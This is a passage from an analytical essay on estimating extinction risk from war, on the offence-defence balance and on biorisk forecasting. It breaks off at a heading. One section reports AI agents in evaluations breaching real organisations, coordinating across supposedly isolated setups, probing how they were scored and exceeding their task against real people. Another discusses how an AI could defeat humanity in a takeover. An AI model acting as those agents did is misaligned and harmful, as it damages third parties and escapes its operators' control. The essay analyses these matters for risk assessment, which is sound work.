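Researchers mostly agree on k, however. Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 interstate wars since 1823 with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and found k to be about 0.53, give or take 0.07. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports 0.54, 0.63 and 0.64 from three databases that cover different periods and types of conflict. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts the results of Clauset, Braumoeller and Lars-Erik Cederman between 0.5 and 0.7. If we extend the curve from Clauset's threshold to 8 billion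 deaths, a k of 0.5 gives a probability only about 16 times as high as a k of 0.7, whereas the two opening estimates differ by a factor of two billion.

### Braumoeller's extrapolation

Clauset used his curve to estimate a 43% chance per century of another war at least as deadly to combatants as the Second World War, assuming the underlying risk stays constant. Braumoeller extended his own curve much further. According to the Mershon Center, he thought that only chance separates a small war from a very large one, so he saw no need for a separate theory of the largest wars.

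Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, drew out what Braumoeller's curve implies. A given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If a new war begins every two years, a century contains 50 wars, and the chance that at least one of them kills 8 billion is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

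The same calculation gives a 22% chance of a war twice as deadly as the Second World War.

Clare adjusted these figures because Braumoeller counted only battle deaths. Wars also kill civilians, so a war could end humanity with far fewer than 8 billion battle deaths, and Clare therefore doubled the chance of extinction per war. But he also gave 65% weight to the hypothesis that war has declined since 1945. Under that hypothesis, he assumed 80% fewer wars, each with half the chance of escalating to extinction. His overall estimate for 2023 to 2099 was 0.95%. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) converts this to 0.0124% a year, which is the one in 8,000 above.

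Clauset's fit gives nearly the same risk per war as Braumoeller's. Of the 95 wars in his data, 51 lie on the curve, so the chance that a given war kills 8 billion is (51/95) × (8 billion/7,061)^(−0.53), or about 3 in 10,000. The weak point is therefore the length of the extrapolation, as Spagat objected, rather than the arithmetic.

### Grilo's estimates

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, fitted curves to the share of humanity killed each year instead of the number killed in each war. He argues that a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not end the species, because people would go on having children. World population grew by almost 5% during the Second World War. Clare objected that the method assumes the years are independent, but major wars last several years.

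Grilo's first analysis covered 1816 to 2014 and used the same database as Braumoeller. He kept only the worst tenth of the years, about 20 of them, and fitted all 111 types of curve in a standard statistics library to the data for those years. Each curve gave the probability that everyone would die in a year from the worst tenth, which he multiplied by 10% to get the risk in any given year. The database counts only combatant deaths, so he assumed that civilians made up half of the dead. His preferred estimate, the median from the 100 best-fitting curves, was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or one in 16 trillion.

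His second analysis used a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. The catalogue misses many early conflicts. Its compiler, Peter Brecke, guessed that it records 3% to 5% of the deaths in 1400, rising to about 90% by 1900, so Grilo scaled up the deaths accordingly. Across the fitted curves, the annual chance of extinction had a median of zero, a mean of 0.592% and a 95th percentile of about 5%.

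He put more weight on a simpler method. He fitted power laws to the 601 years in the catalogue, then to the worst 600, and so on down to the worst two. He got about the same annual risk as Clare when he used roughly the worst half of the years, but 8.98 × 10⁻¹² when he used only the worst 32.

| Data and method | Annual chance that a war kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Deaths per war, Braumoeller's power law, one war every two years | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
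| The same, with Clare's adjustments | 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yearly deaths 1816–2014, power law | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yearly deaths 1816–2014, mean of the 100 best curves | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Yearly deaths 1816–2014, median of the same 100 curves | 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Yearly deaths 1400–2000, mean of the fitted curves | 5.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Yearly deaths 1400–2000, median of the same curves | 0 |
| Yearly deaths 1400–2000, power law through the 32 worst years | 9.0 × 10⁻¹² |

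### What drives the gap

Switching from deaths per war to deaths per year explains almost none of the gap. When Grilo fitted a power law to his yearly data for 1816 to 2014, he got nearly the same answer as Clare.

The type of curve matters far more. One alternative is the generalised Pareto distribution, a family that includes the power law but also curves with a hard upper limit. The member of this family that best fitted the same 20 years gave an extinction risk of exactly zero. The two curves look much alike within the range of the data but separate beyond the worst recorded year, where there are no observations to choose between them. Clare and a colleague, Rani Martin, had noticed the same difficulty in the academic literature. Of the seven studies they reviewed that had fitted power laws to war deaths, only two had tried other curves, and both found that at least one alternative also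 fitted well.

The choice of average matters even more. The mean risk across Grilo's 100 best curves for 1816 to 2014 is about 20 billion times the median, because a few curves give high risks and most give practically none.

In the longer record, the estimate depends most on how many years are fitted. The probability of exceeding a given death toll falls slowly with the toll among the milder years and steeply among the worst ones, so a line fitted to the worst years gives a much lower probability of extinction. Grilo argues that the most extreme years are the best guide to extinction and that 32 of them are enough. But when he added the thirty-third worst year, the estimate rose about 19-fold, to 1.72 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too large a change from one data point for the estimate to be reliable.

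The 32 years also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. After the correction for missing records, the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War. Successive years of one war may well have similar death tolls, and when the highest values in a sample are similar, the curve appears to drop sharply just beyond them. The correction is also doubtful here, because it multiplies the recorded deaths of around 1630 nearly twelvefold, although the catalogue is most complete for Europe, where the war took place. Brecke warned that his figures for the correction were little better than a wild guess. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

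Clauset notes that uncertainty about a power law tends to be greatest in the upper tail. Chance can therefore make the largest few values drop steeply even if the true curve does not bend. After reading a draft of the first analysis, he told Grilo that calculations like these were fun but not science. Grilo agreed that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but hoped they would at least show how much room there is to doubt high estimates.

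### If the thin-tailed model is wrong

Several readers objected that 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ leaves out the chance that the model behind it is mistaken. Suppose someone is 99% confident in that model and gives a 1% chance to the power law behind Clare's estimate. The overall annual risk is then

0.99 × 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ + 0.01 × 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.24 × 10⁻⁶.

The result, about one in 800,000, is about 20 million times the thin-tailed figure. Setting the thin-tailed risk to zero would not change the result's first three digits. The power law would add no more to the total than the thin-tailed model only if the person gave it about a one in two billion chance of being right, and twenty bad years are too little evidence to justify that much confidence in the shape of a curve.

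Grilo replied that how much weight a model deserves depends partly on what it predicts. Some of his curves for 1400 to 2000 put the annual risk near 5%, and he points out that humanity would then have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries. The overall mean of 0.592% has the same problem, since it implies only about a 3% chance of survival. But our survival is hardly any evidence against the power law, because at Clare's 0.0124% a year, the chance of surviving 601 years is about 93%.

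He also defended using the median. If one expert gives a probability of 10% and another gives 0.1%, their mean is about 5%, and it stays at about 5% if the second expert changes to 0.01%. The mean discards most of what the second expert knows. Medians have also done better than means on a major forecasting site. These are good reasons to use medians for forecasters, who may each know something the others don't. But the 111 curves are competing descriptions of the same few years, so the probability of extinction is the average of the probabilities calculated from them, weighted by the chance that each curve is correct. Equal weights would also be hard to defend, because the list includes only the curves that programmers had put in the library.

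His best argument is that any of his fitted curves with an annual risk as high as Clare's also implies that a war killing at least 10% of humanity in a year would have at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. He considers this far too high. Clare found it high but not ludicrous, and accepted that his own estimate might be about ten times too large. Even if Clare's estimate is cut tenfold, the 1% chance in the example still produces a risk about two million times the thin-tailed figure.

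### The limit set by world population

Because a power law has no upper limit, it implies that a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion. Since 80 billion deaths are impossible, Grilo infers that the true curve must bend downwards, and he sees the steep drop among the worst years as evidence that it does.

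The curve must end at 8 billion, but we can't infer from this how far below 8 billion it begins to bend. With k = 0.5, Cirillo and Taleb's transformation from the previous section cuts the chance of a war that kills 99% of humanity by only a little more than half. It cuts the chance of a war that kills everyone to zero, but only because of how they wrote the formula, which is no evidence that the last 80 million people would survive.

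The value of k doesn't help us find the bend. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* reports a k of about 0.51 for earthquakes, close to its values for war. Each earthquake shakes only part of the world, so none could kill everyone, but we know this from geology and not from the death tolls.

For war, the equivalent knowledge would be an explanation of why some wars keep growing. Several things could plausibly limit that growth. Public pressure for peace may increase as a larger share of the population has to fight, the logistics of a war on many fronts may become unmanageable, and it is hard to see how conventional fighting would reach every farmer in Australia.

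*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) looked for brakes on escalation in yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Deaths in civil wars were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor. After three tenfold rises in a row, a war that killed 10,000 people in its first year would kill 10 million in its fourth. Models that left out escalation did not produce wars as large as the real ones.

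The most intense civil wars tended to become less deadly the following year, which limited their final size, but Clauset and colleagues found a persistent risk of further escalation in wars between states. That risk gives the power law some theoretical support that its rivals mostly lack. But the evidence on interstate wars came from only 18 conflicts that lasted more than a year, none remotely as large as the Second World War. We can infer little from them about whether a war that had already killed a billion people would keep growing.

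### Weapons that nobody built

The curves in all these studies describe wars that people fought with weapons they had built and chosen to use. The pseudonymous writer Gwern explained why this matters in a comment on Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), an essay that cites six centuries of war deaths as evidence about new technology. The physicist Edward Teller conceived of a "backyard bomb", so powerful that its owner would not need to deliver it to the enemy. Engineers could also "salt" nuclear bombs with materials that produce long-lasting radioactive fallout. Gwern sees no serious scientific doubt that multi-gigaton bombs are feasible, or that a fairly small number of salted bombs could make much of the earth uninhabitable, at a modest cost relative to national income. Governments did not build these weapons because a country gains nothing by poisoning the land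 its own people live on.

These weapons therefore do not appear in the data, and a curve fitted to past deaths would look the same whether or not the weapons were feasible. Full-scale nuclear war is also absent, which may be partly due to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them.

Gwern also rejects the reply that billions of people have lived and none has destroyed the world. Only the leaders of a few nuclear powers could ever consider such weapons, so there have been perhaps fewer than ten trials. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten refusals in a row would still be compatible with a 26% chance that the next government would accept. The true chance is probably lower, because governments had reasons to refuse. If they refused because the weapons are militarily useless, other governments will probably refuse too.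 This is much less reassuring for a weapon that a small group could make, since such a group might want the destruction for its own sake.

Grilo answers that weapons also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, and that the record still suggests a tiny risk. This is a fair answer for machine guns and bombers, because armies used them on a vast scale and the death tolls include their effects. It is much weaker for hydrogen bombs. They existed for nearly the last fifty years of his data, but no state has used one in war, so the data reflect only the decisions not to use them.

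Another critic applied Grilo's method to asteroids. Two centuries of asteroid deaths would imply a practically zero chance of an impact that kills a billion people, whatever astronomers had learned from craters and telescopes. Grilo replied that the war data come much closer to the outcome being estimated. In the worst year of his first dataset, war killed about 0.3% of humanity, so extinction would require a toll about 330 times as large. For asteroids, the gap is a factor of at least ten million. He is right that this makes war deaths the better evidence, if future wars resemble past ones. But a weapon that could kill everyone might do so in a single step, without the gradual escalation that produced the curve.

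For weapons able to kill everyone, a fitted tail can at most show how often an occasion for using them might arise. Clauset's estimate of a 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War concerns an event at the edge of his data. To estimate the risk of extinction from such a war, a forecaster has to multiply that figure by the chance that someone in the war would use one of these weapons, and by the chance that it would succeed. The risk is about 0.4% per century if those two chances multiply to 1%, and negligible if they multiply to one in a million. Evidence about the two chances has to come from physics, biology and what we know about the people who would control the weapons.

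## Attack and defence after earlier technical revolutions

Many fears about new technology rest on the idea that it will help attackers more than defenders, for example by letting anyone design a virus while vaccines still take months. The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend, for given actors and a given technology. In the essay Gwern was commenting on, Maxwell Tabarrok uses the record of war deaths to argue that past technological revolutions hardly changed this balance, and that AI probably won't either.

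In his graph covering 1400 to 2013, war deaths per head of world population vary widely from year to year but have almost no long-run trend. The death rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and bombers. No invention since 1650 has moved the rate far outside its range from 1400 to 1650.

Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Criminals do spread viruses and ransomware, but they have not endangered a large share of the internet economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage over the others. A forecaster in the 1970s might have expected disaster if told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen about a millionfold, without a noticeable rise in biological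 attacks. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who expect AI to be different.

His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers usually have to defend something too. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and hackers have to secure their own computers. If a technology makes hacking easier, it also makes hackers easier to hack, so the balance of power may not change much. He therefore expects AI to change the world as the industrial revolution did, rather than by enabling small groups to destroy whole countries.

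The explanation indicates where the trend should hold and where it might not. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with an AI-designed bioweapon is not also a defender. David Manheim, another commenter, concluded that if Tabarrok has correctly explained the past, we should worry more about such weapons, because what kept earlier conflicts in balance would be missing. War deaths are also a poor measure of what lone attackers can do. Another reader noted that rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people one killer can shoot, but such killings are far too few to affect a graph of the world's wars.

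### O'Keefe's four replies

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replied with a hostile AI in mind. He first argued that war deaths do not measure the balance. The balance usually describes a pair of states and a particular territory, so unlike carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, it has no single worldwide level. Deaths could also rise whether attack or defence had the advantage. Theorists expect more wars when attacking is easy and longer wars when defending is easy, and the First World War shows how deadly long wars can be.

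O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. This suggests a long-term shift towards conquest, but territory has some of the same problems as deaths as a measure. Roads, writing and tax collection also make large states possible, regardless of whether attack or defence has the advantage.

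He then argued that a temporary advantage can be decisive. Many states have completely destroyed others. The conquerors may later have lost their advantage and had to defend themselves, but the societies they had destroyed did not come back. A worldwide average can therefore stay flat even when some of the people it covers are totally defeated, and pessimists about AI fear a single such defeat with humanity on the losing side.

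O'Keefe also doubts that an AI would have to defend against its own weapons. States copy each other's inventions, so a state that develops a powerful new weapon soon needs a defence against it. But an AI might exploit human weaknesses that it does not share. His crude example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable, which would hardly threaten a system that no longer needed people to maintain it. An AI might also keep its weapons secret or build weapons that people could not operate. The argument applies only to an AI that could run its own power stations and repair its own machines, but Tabarrok's explanation of the stable record would not cover such an AI.

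Finally, O'Keefe argued that the worst wars had grown deadlier. On the same graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several did in each later century. Grilo replied that since the fifteenth century, the highest death rate had risen three times and fallen twice from one century to the next. With such a fat tail, Grilo argued, a slight appearance of growth does not establish a trend. In May 2024, O'Keefe wrote that this comment and Grilo's work on extinction had moved him significantly away from the argument.

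He was right to back down, because early records, including the catalogue that Grilo used, miss so many war deaths that the gaps alone could produce the same pattern. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of O'Keefe's essay added that wars became more synchronised. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population, but it hardly affected the world total. The world wars involved much of the planet at once, so they raised the world's death rate even where each country lost a smaller share of its people.

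### War deaths as a measure of the balance

O'Keefe's objection to the measure has support from research on war. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article shaped the modern theory, argued that states feel less secure and fight more often when attacking is easier than defending. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) tested this against European history. Weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, so Fearon judged the balance by how wars went. Shorter wars with fewer sieges and more decisive battles indicate a stronger offence.

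By this standard, defence was strong from 1648 to 1789. Improved fortresses forced armies into one siege after another, and Frederick the Great complained that the most a prince could expect from great military advantages was a small frontier town or some territory not worth the cost. Napoleon's mass armies, and later the railways, made quick and total victories possible. If Jervis was right, the nineteenth century should have been more violent than the earlier period, but it was more peaceful.

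| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

The comparison of deaths is weaker than the comparison of how often wars began. Fearon used the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and the First World War as boundaries between periods, so his averages leave out some of the deadliest wars in European history. He also found some evidence for Jervis's view. Neighbouring states fight each other far more often than distant ones, and the great powers have avoided war with each other since the invention of nuclear weapons, which he thinks favour the defender.

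Fearon's explanation for the peaceful nineteenth century is that a strong offence makes war a bigger gamble. Suppose a ruler values territory by the square root of the share of the region he controls, so that keeping what he has matters more to him than adding to it. A war with equal chances of total victory and total defeat is worth 0.5 to him. If a stalemate that leaves him with half the region is equally likely as a third outcome, the war is worth (0 + 1 + √0.5)/3, or about 0.57. Both wars give him half the region on average, but he prefers the one that could end in stalemate. No great-power monarch lost his throne because of a war between 1648 and the French Revolution. Between 1815 and 1975, according to research that Fearon cites, 44% of governments that started a war and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years.

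Bressler, Trager and Dafoe reach a related conclusion in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, using a mathematical model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states keep small armies and stay at peace when defence is very strong, while very strong offence makes war likely but usually short. Outcomes are worst in between, where the states need large armies to deter each other and any wars are long and destructive. If the model is roughly right, a steady shift towards offence would make wars more destructive at first and then less so, and deaths from war could stay flat despite a large change in the balance.

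The flat graph therefore supports a narrower claim than Tabarrok's, namely that technology has not had a dominant effect on how many people die in war. Ben Stewart, commenting on the essay, thought it made a good case for this but not for a stable balance between attack and defence. Cannon defeated castles, machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War, and tanks later helped attackers. Tabarrok would have to explain such cases away to show that technology does not change the balance.

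Even if Tabarrok is right that the balance between attack and defence is stable, he may be wrong to find this reassuring about an AI takeover. Fearon warns against confusing the offence–defence balance with the balance of power. Germany used tanks better than its neighbours at the start of the Second World War and quickly conquered much of Europe. Yet when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank forces, many analysts thought that defence had the advantage. Tanks gave Germany a lead over its neighbours but may have done little to make attack easier in general. O'Keefe's worry about a temporary advantage is mostly about the balance of power. An AI that developed a decisive technology first could defeat humanity even if the technology would favour defenders once both sides had it.

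### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at the same rate. In one of their models, a computer system contains N unknown flaws. The attacker has enough resources to find A of them and the defender D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

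E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. The number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but it later helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows about.

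A land invasion follows the same pattern in their model. A small defending army leaves weak points along the border where the attacker can concentrate its forces, while a large enough army can hold the whole border. Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If each interceptor stops 90% of the missiles aimed at a ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors give about one hit, and a hundred against a hundred give about ten. A defender cannot easily deploy enough interceptors to cover the whole sky, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

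The software model may help explain why cheaper computing did not upset the balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear, but programmers have added enormous amounts of code since the 1970s. If the number of flaws grows as fast as both sides' ability to find them, the share that attackers can use stays the same. An AI that found flaws much faster than programmers created them would end this stability. If both sides made equal effort, the change would first favour attackers, then begin to favour defenders once each side was finding more than half of the flaws. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides used similar tools and so tended to find the same flaws.

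Defenders still have to fix a flaw after finding it. Another reader of Tabarrok's essay, finm, suggested that speed itself could favour attackers if part of defence always takes a fixed amount of time, for example because people have to approve each repair. A week's delay matters little if attackers need months to exploit a flaw, but a great deal if they need only an afternoon.

### What AI systems can now do

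Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that AI systems have become much better at attacking computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It gives them security tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest ones they can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the best models properly.

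AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a much more secure one, Zero Energy, and did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

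These results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended organisation. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the simulated network or responding to the attack. One standard protection was switched off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

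Defenders can buy the same skill as attackers, so a cheap attack does not in itself mean that the balance has shifted. If $168 pays for a successful break-in, it might also pay for a search that finds the weakness first. AISI says defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws. Defenders may also get access first, since developers restrict some of the strongest capabilities, but that head start is short. AISI found that models anyone can download were recently only four to seven months behind the leading closed models on security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

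Defenders could easily waste those months. Haigh urges organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor. He admits that none of his advice is new, which suggests that many organisations have yet to follow it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building a national cyber defence that uses AI, but this may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. If the length of the attacks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double more than twelve times in that period. The trend may not last that long, but the comparison shows how much attacks could advance while a defence is being built.

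### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents have also attacked real organisations without anyone intending it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

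Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In a separate incident at AISI, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations as a result and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work.

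The breaches are better evidence than the simulations in one respect, because the agents got past the defences of working organisations. They also weaken Tabarrok's explanation for the stable record, because the agents attacked without having any territory, money or computers of their own to defend. The companies running them had a great deal to lose, but this did not restrain the agents because the companies did not know what the agents were doing. Nor would the agents have been restrained by the fear of defeat that may have made nineteenth-century rulers cautious. That fear is weak even for human hackers, since a failed cyberattack harms the attacker far less than a lost war, as Matthew Rendall noted in a comment on Tabarrok's essay.

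Still, a few successful attacks cannot show that attacking has become easier relative to defending. We would also need to know how many similar attacks failed and how much the victims had invested in their defences. The same is true of the recent AI-assisted attacks The Jakarta Post mentions on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's measures of the balance between attack and defence divides the defender's spending by the least an attacker would have to spend to achieve a given result. If that ratio rose, the balance would have shifted towards attack. To estimate it for cyberattacks, researchers would need figures for losses over many years and for both sides' spending. AISI's tests measure neither losses nor defenders' spending, and the reports on the agent incidents cover only a few cases.

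Tabarrok's case for stability has the same gap. He gives no series of losses from cyberattacks, and his spending figure covers only the US military's cybersecurity budget, which grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold in total. He considers this in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share of it. The figure leaves out spending by companies, other governments and attackers. One reader of his essay objected that so little is public about offensive cyber operations that outsiders can hardly judge the balance.

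The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows a large change in capability but not a change in the balance between attack and defence. Tabarrok's observation that cyberattacks have stayed contained still holds, since none of the incidents came close to endangering a large share of the internet economy. But his inference from it is weaker than it was in 2023. While computers became ten million times cheaper, skilled people still had to find the weaknesses in a well-protected network, and their scarcity limited both attackers and defenders. AI models can now do some of that work for a few hundred dollars. This is a specific reason to expect the past record to be a poor guide, which is what Tabarrok asked critics to provide. It does not show which side will gain, which depends largely on how quickly defenders can repair the weaknesses that the models find.

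## The Rees–Pinker bet on a biological disaster

In 2017, Pinker accepted a public bet with the astronomer Martin Rees, who had predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident as harmful as an attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment, so the prediction could come true with fewer than a million deaths. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

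Rees thought that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. In the original argument, which the science writer Matt Ridley quotes, he worried about organised terrorists and also "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He expected rules on dangerous technologies to be about as hard to enforce as drug laws. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which he wrote with Pinker, Rees accepted that the declines in violence and disease Pinker had documented were real, but warned that they could make people overconfident. An investor can lose many years of gradual gains in one crash, and rare extreme events similarly dominate the risk in biotechnology.

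Pinker agreed that pandemics have a fat tail, but argued that predictions of doom are easy to make and had all proved false, and that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it. On Long Bets he counted only two successful bioterror attacks: one by a religious cult, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. He also argued that very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would have daily bombings, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen.

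### How Covid-19 complicated the result

Covid-19 easily passed Rees's threshold. By Ridley's count, it had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, and the two men agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory. When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. Neither man thought this was certain enough, so they put off the decision. In June 2021 they wrote that the bet might never be settled.

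They later found a way to settle it without knowing the origin. In 2022, according to Ridley, they agreed that Rees would win if at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, explains that they took this test from the forecasting site Metaculus. The question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed on 1 January 2025 and resolved as "No", so Pinker won. (Metaculus dates the question to February 2020, although Pinker recalls that the site set it up after the two men had deferred their bet.)

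Ridley, who thinks the virus probably did come from a laboratory, had objected to the test before the deadline because most of the agencies had taken no position and had little reason to, and he saw no chance that China's would blame a Chinese laboratory. The forecasts support his objection. The 588 people who forecast the question on Metaculus gave only a 1% chance that two agencies would make the statement, while Pinker told Ridley he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at about 60%. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, a version of Ridley's article, says a US congressional subcommittee had concluded that a laboratory accident was the most likely origin. In his letter, Pinker says that counter-arguments for an animal origin had influenced him too, and accepts that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question.

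### What one bet can teach

Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that Long Bets requires even odds and equal stakes of at least $200 from each side. Someone who only wanted to win should therefore have taken Rees's side only if he thought a catastrophe more likely than not. Rees also wanted to warn people and fervently hoped to lose, so we can infer little from his stake about the probability he had in mind. People who thought the chance was 5% could not express this by betting at even odds, although a 5% chance of a million casualties is alarming.

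Suppose the true probability was 5% over the roughly four years of the bet. Pinker would then win 19 times out of 20, even though the same risk, repeated over a century, would add up to a 72% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.95²⁵). His victory would be reasonable evidence against someone who had thought the disaster more likely than not. It could hardly distinguish a risk of 5% from a risk of 1%. If both figures seemed equally plausible beforehand, a clear "no" would lower the probability of the 5% figure from 50% to 49%:

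0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

A forecaster who starts out thinking a 1% and a 5% chance of disaster equally likely would need to see 56 such bets in a row end without a disaster to favour 1% by ten to one. A single clear "yes" would be much stronger evidence than a single "no", raising the probability of the 5% figure from 50% to 83%.

The bet did not give a clear answer either way. Someone who accepted Pinker's 60% probability of a laboratory leak would take a weighted average of the two results, 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 49%, and be about 70% confident in the higher risk. So although Pinker won, his own view of the origin implies that the episode should have moved people towards Rees.

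### Recorded attacks and laboratory accidents

Pinker's base rate also depends on what one counts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a database of 130 terrorist attempts to obtain biological agents, 26 of which succeeded. He suspects that such databases miss many failures, because successes are easier to observe and police may not publicise the plots they foil. For one poison, publicly known incidents in the United States average about 0.3 a year, but some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

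If there have been many more attempts than we know of, and still no attack on the scale Rees feared, each attempt must have been less likely to succeed. In an estimate of today's risk, the higher number of attempts and the lower chance of success roughly cancel out. But if technology makes success easier, the unrecorded attempts do imply a higher risk, because more would-be attackers could take advantage of it.

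Accidents should be counted separately because nobody has to intend them. Pinker's observation that few people want mass destruction is a good argument about bioterror, but it doesn't apply to bioerror, the half of the bet that Covid-19 put in doubt. On Long Bets, he mentioned an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility that killed 66 people. The joint article adds that foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory in 2007 and caused a serious outbreak among livestock. Righetti also lists the 1977 influenza as a possible accidental release. If people did cause that outbreak, which spread around the world, a pandemic of human origin had already occurred when Rees made his prediction.

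An accident rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of laboratories. According to the joint article, researchers study and modify dangerous pathogens in many hundreds of laboratories. If that number doubles and each laboratory stays equally safe, the expected number of accidents doubles, so a count from a period with fewer laboratories would understate the present risk. Better safety could offset the growth, but a list of past leaks does not show whether it has.

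### More capable people, equally rare intent

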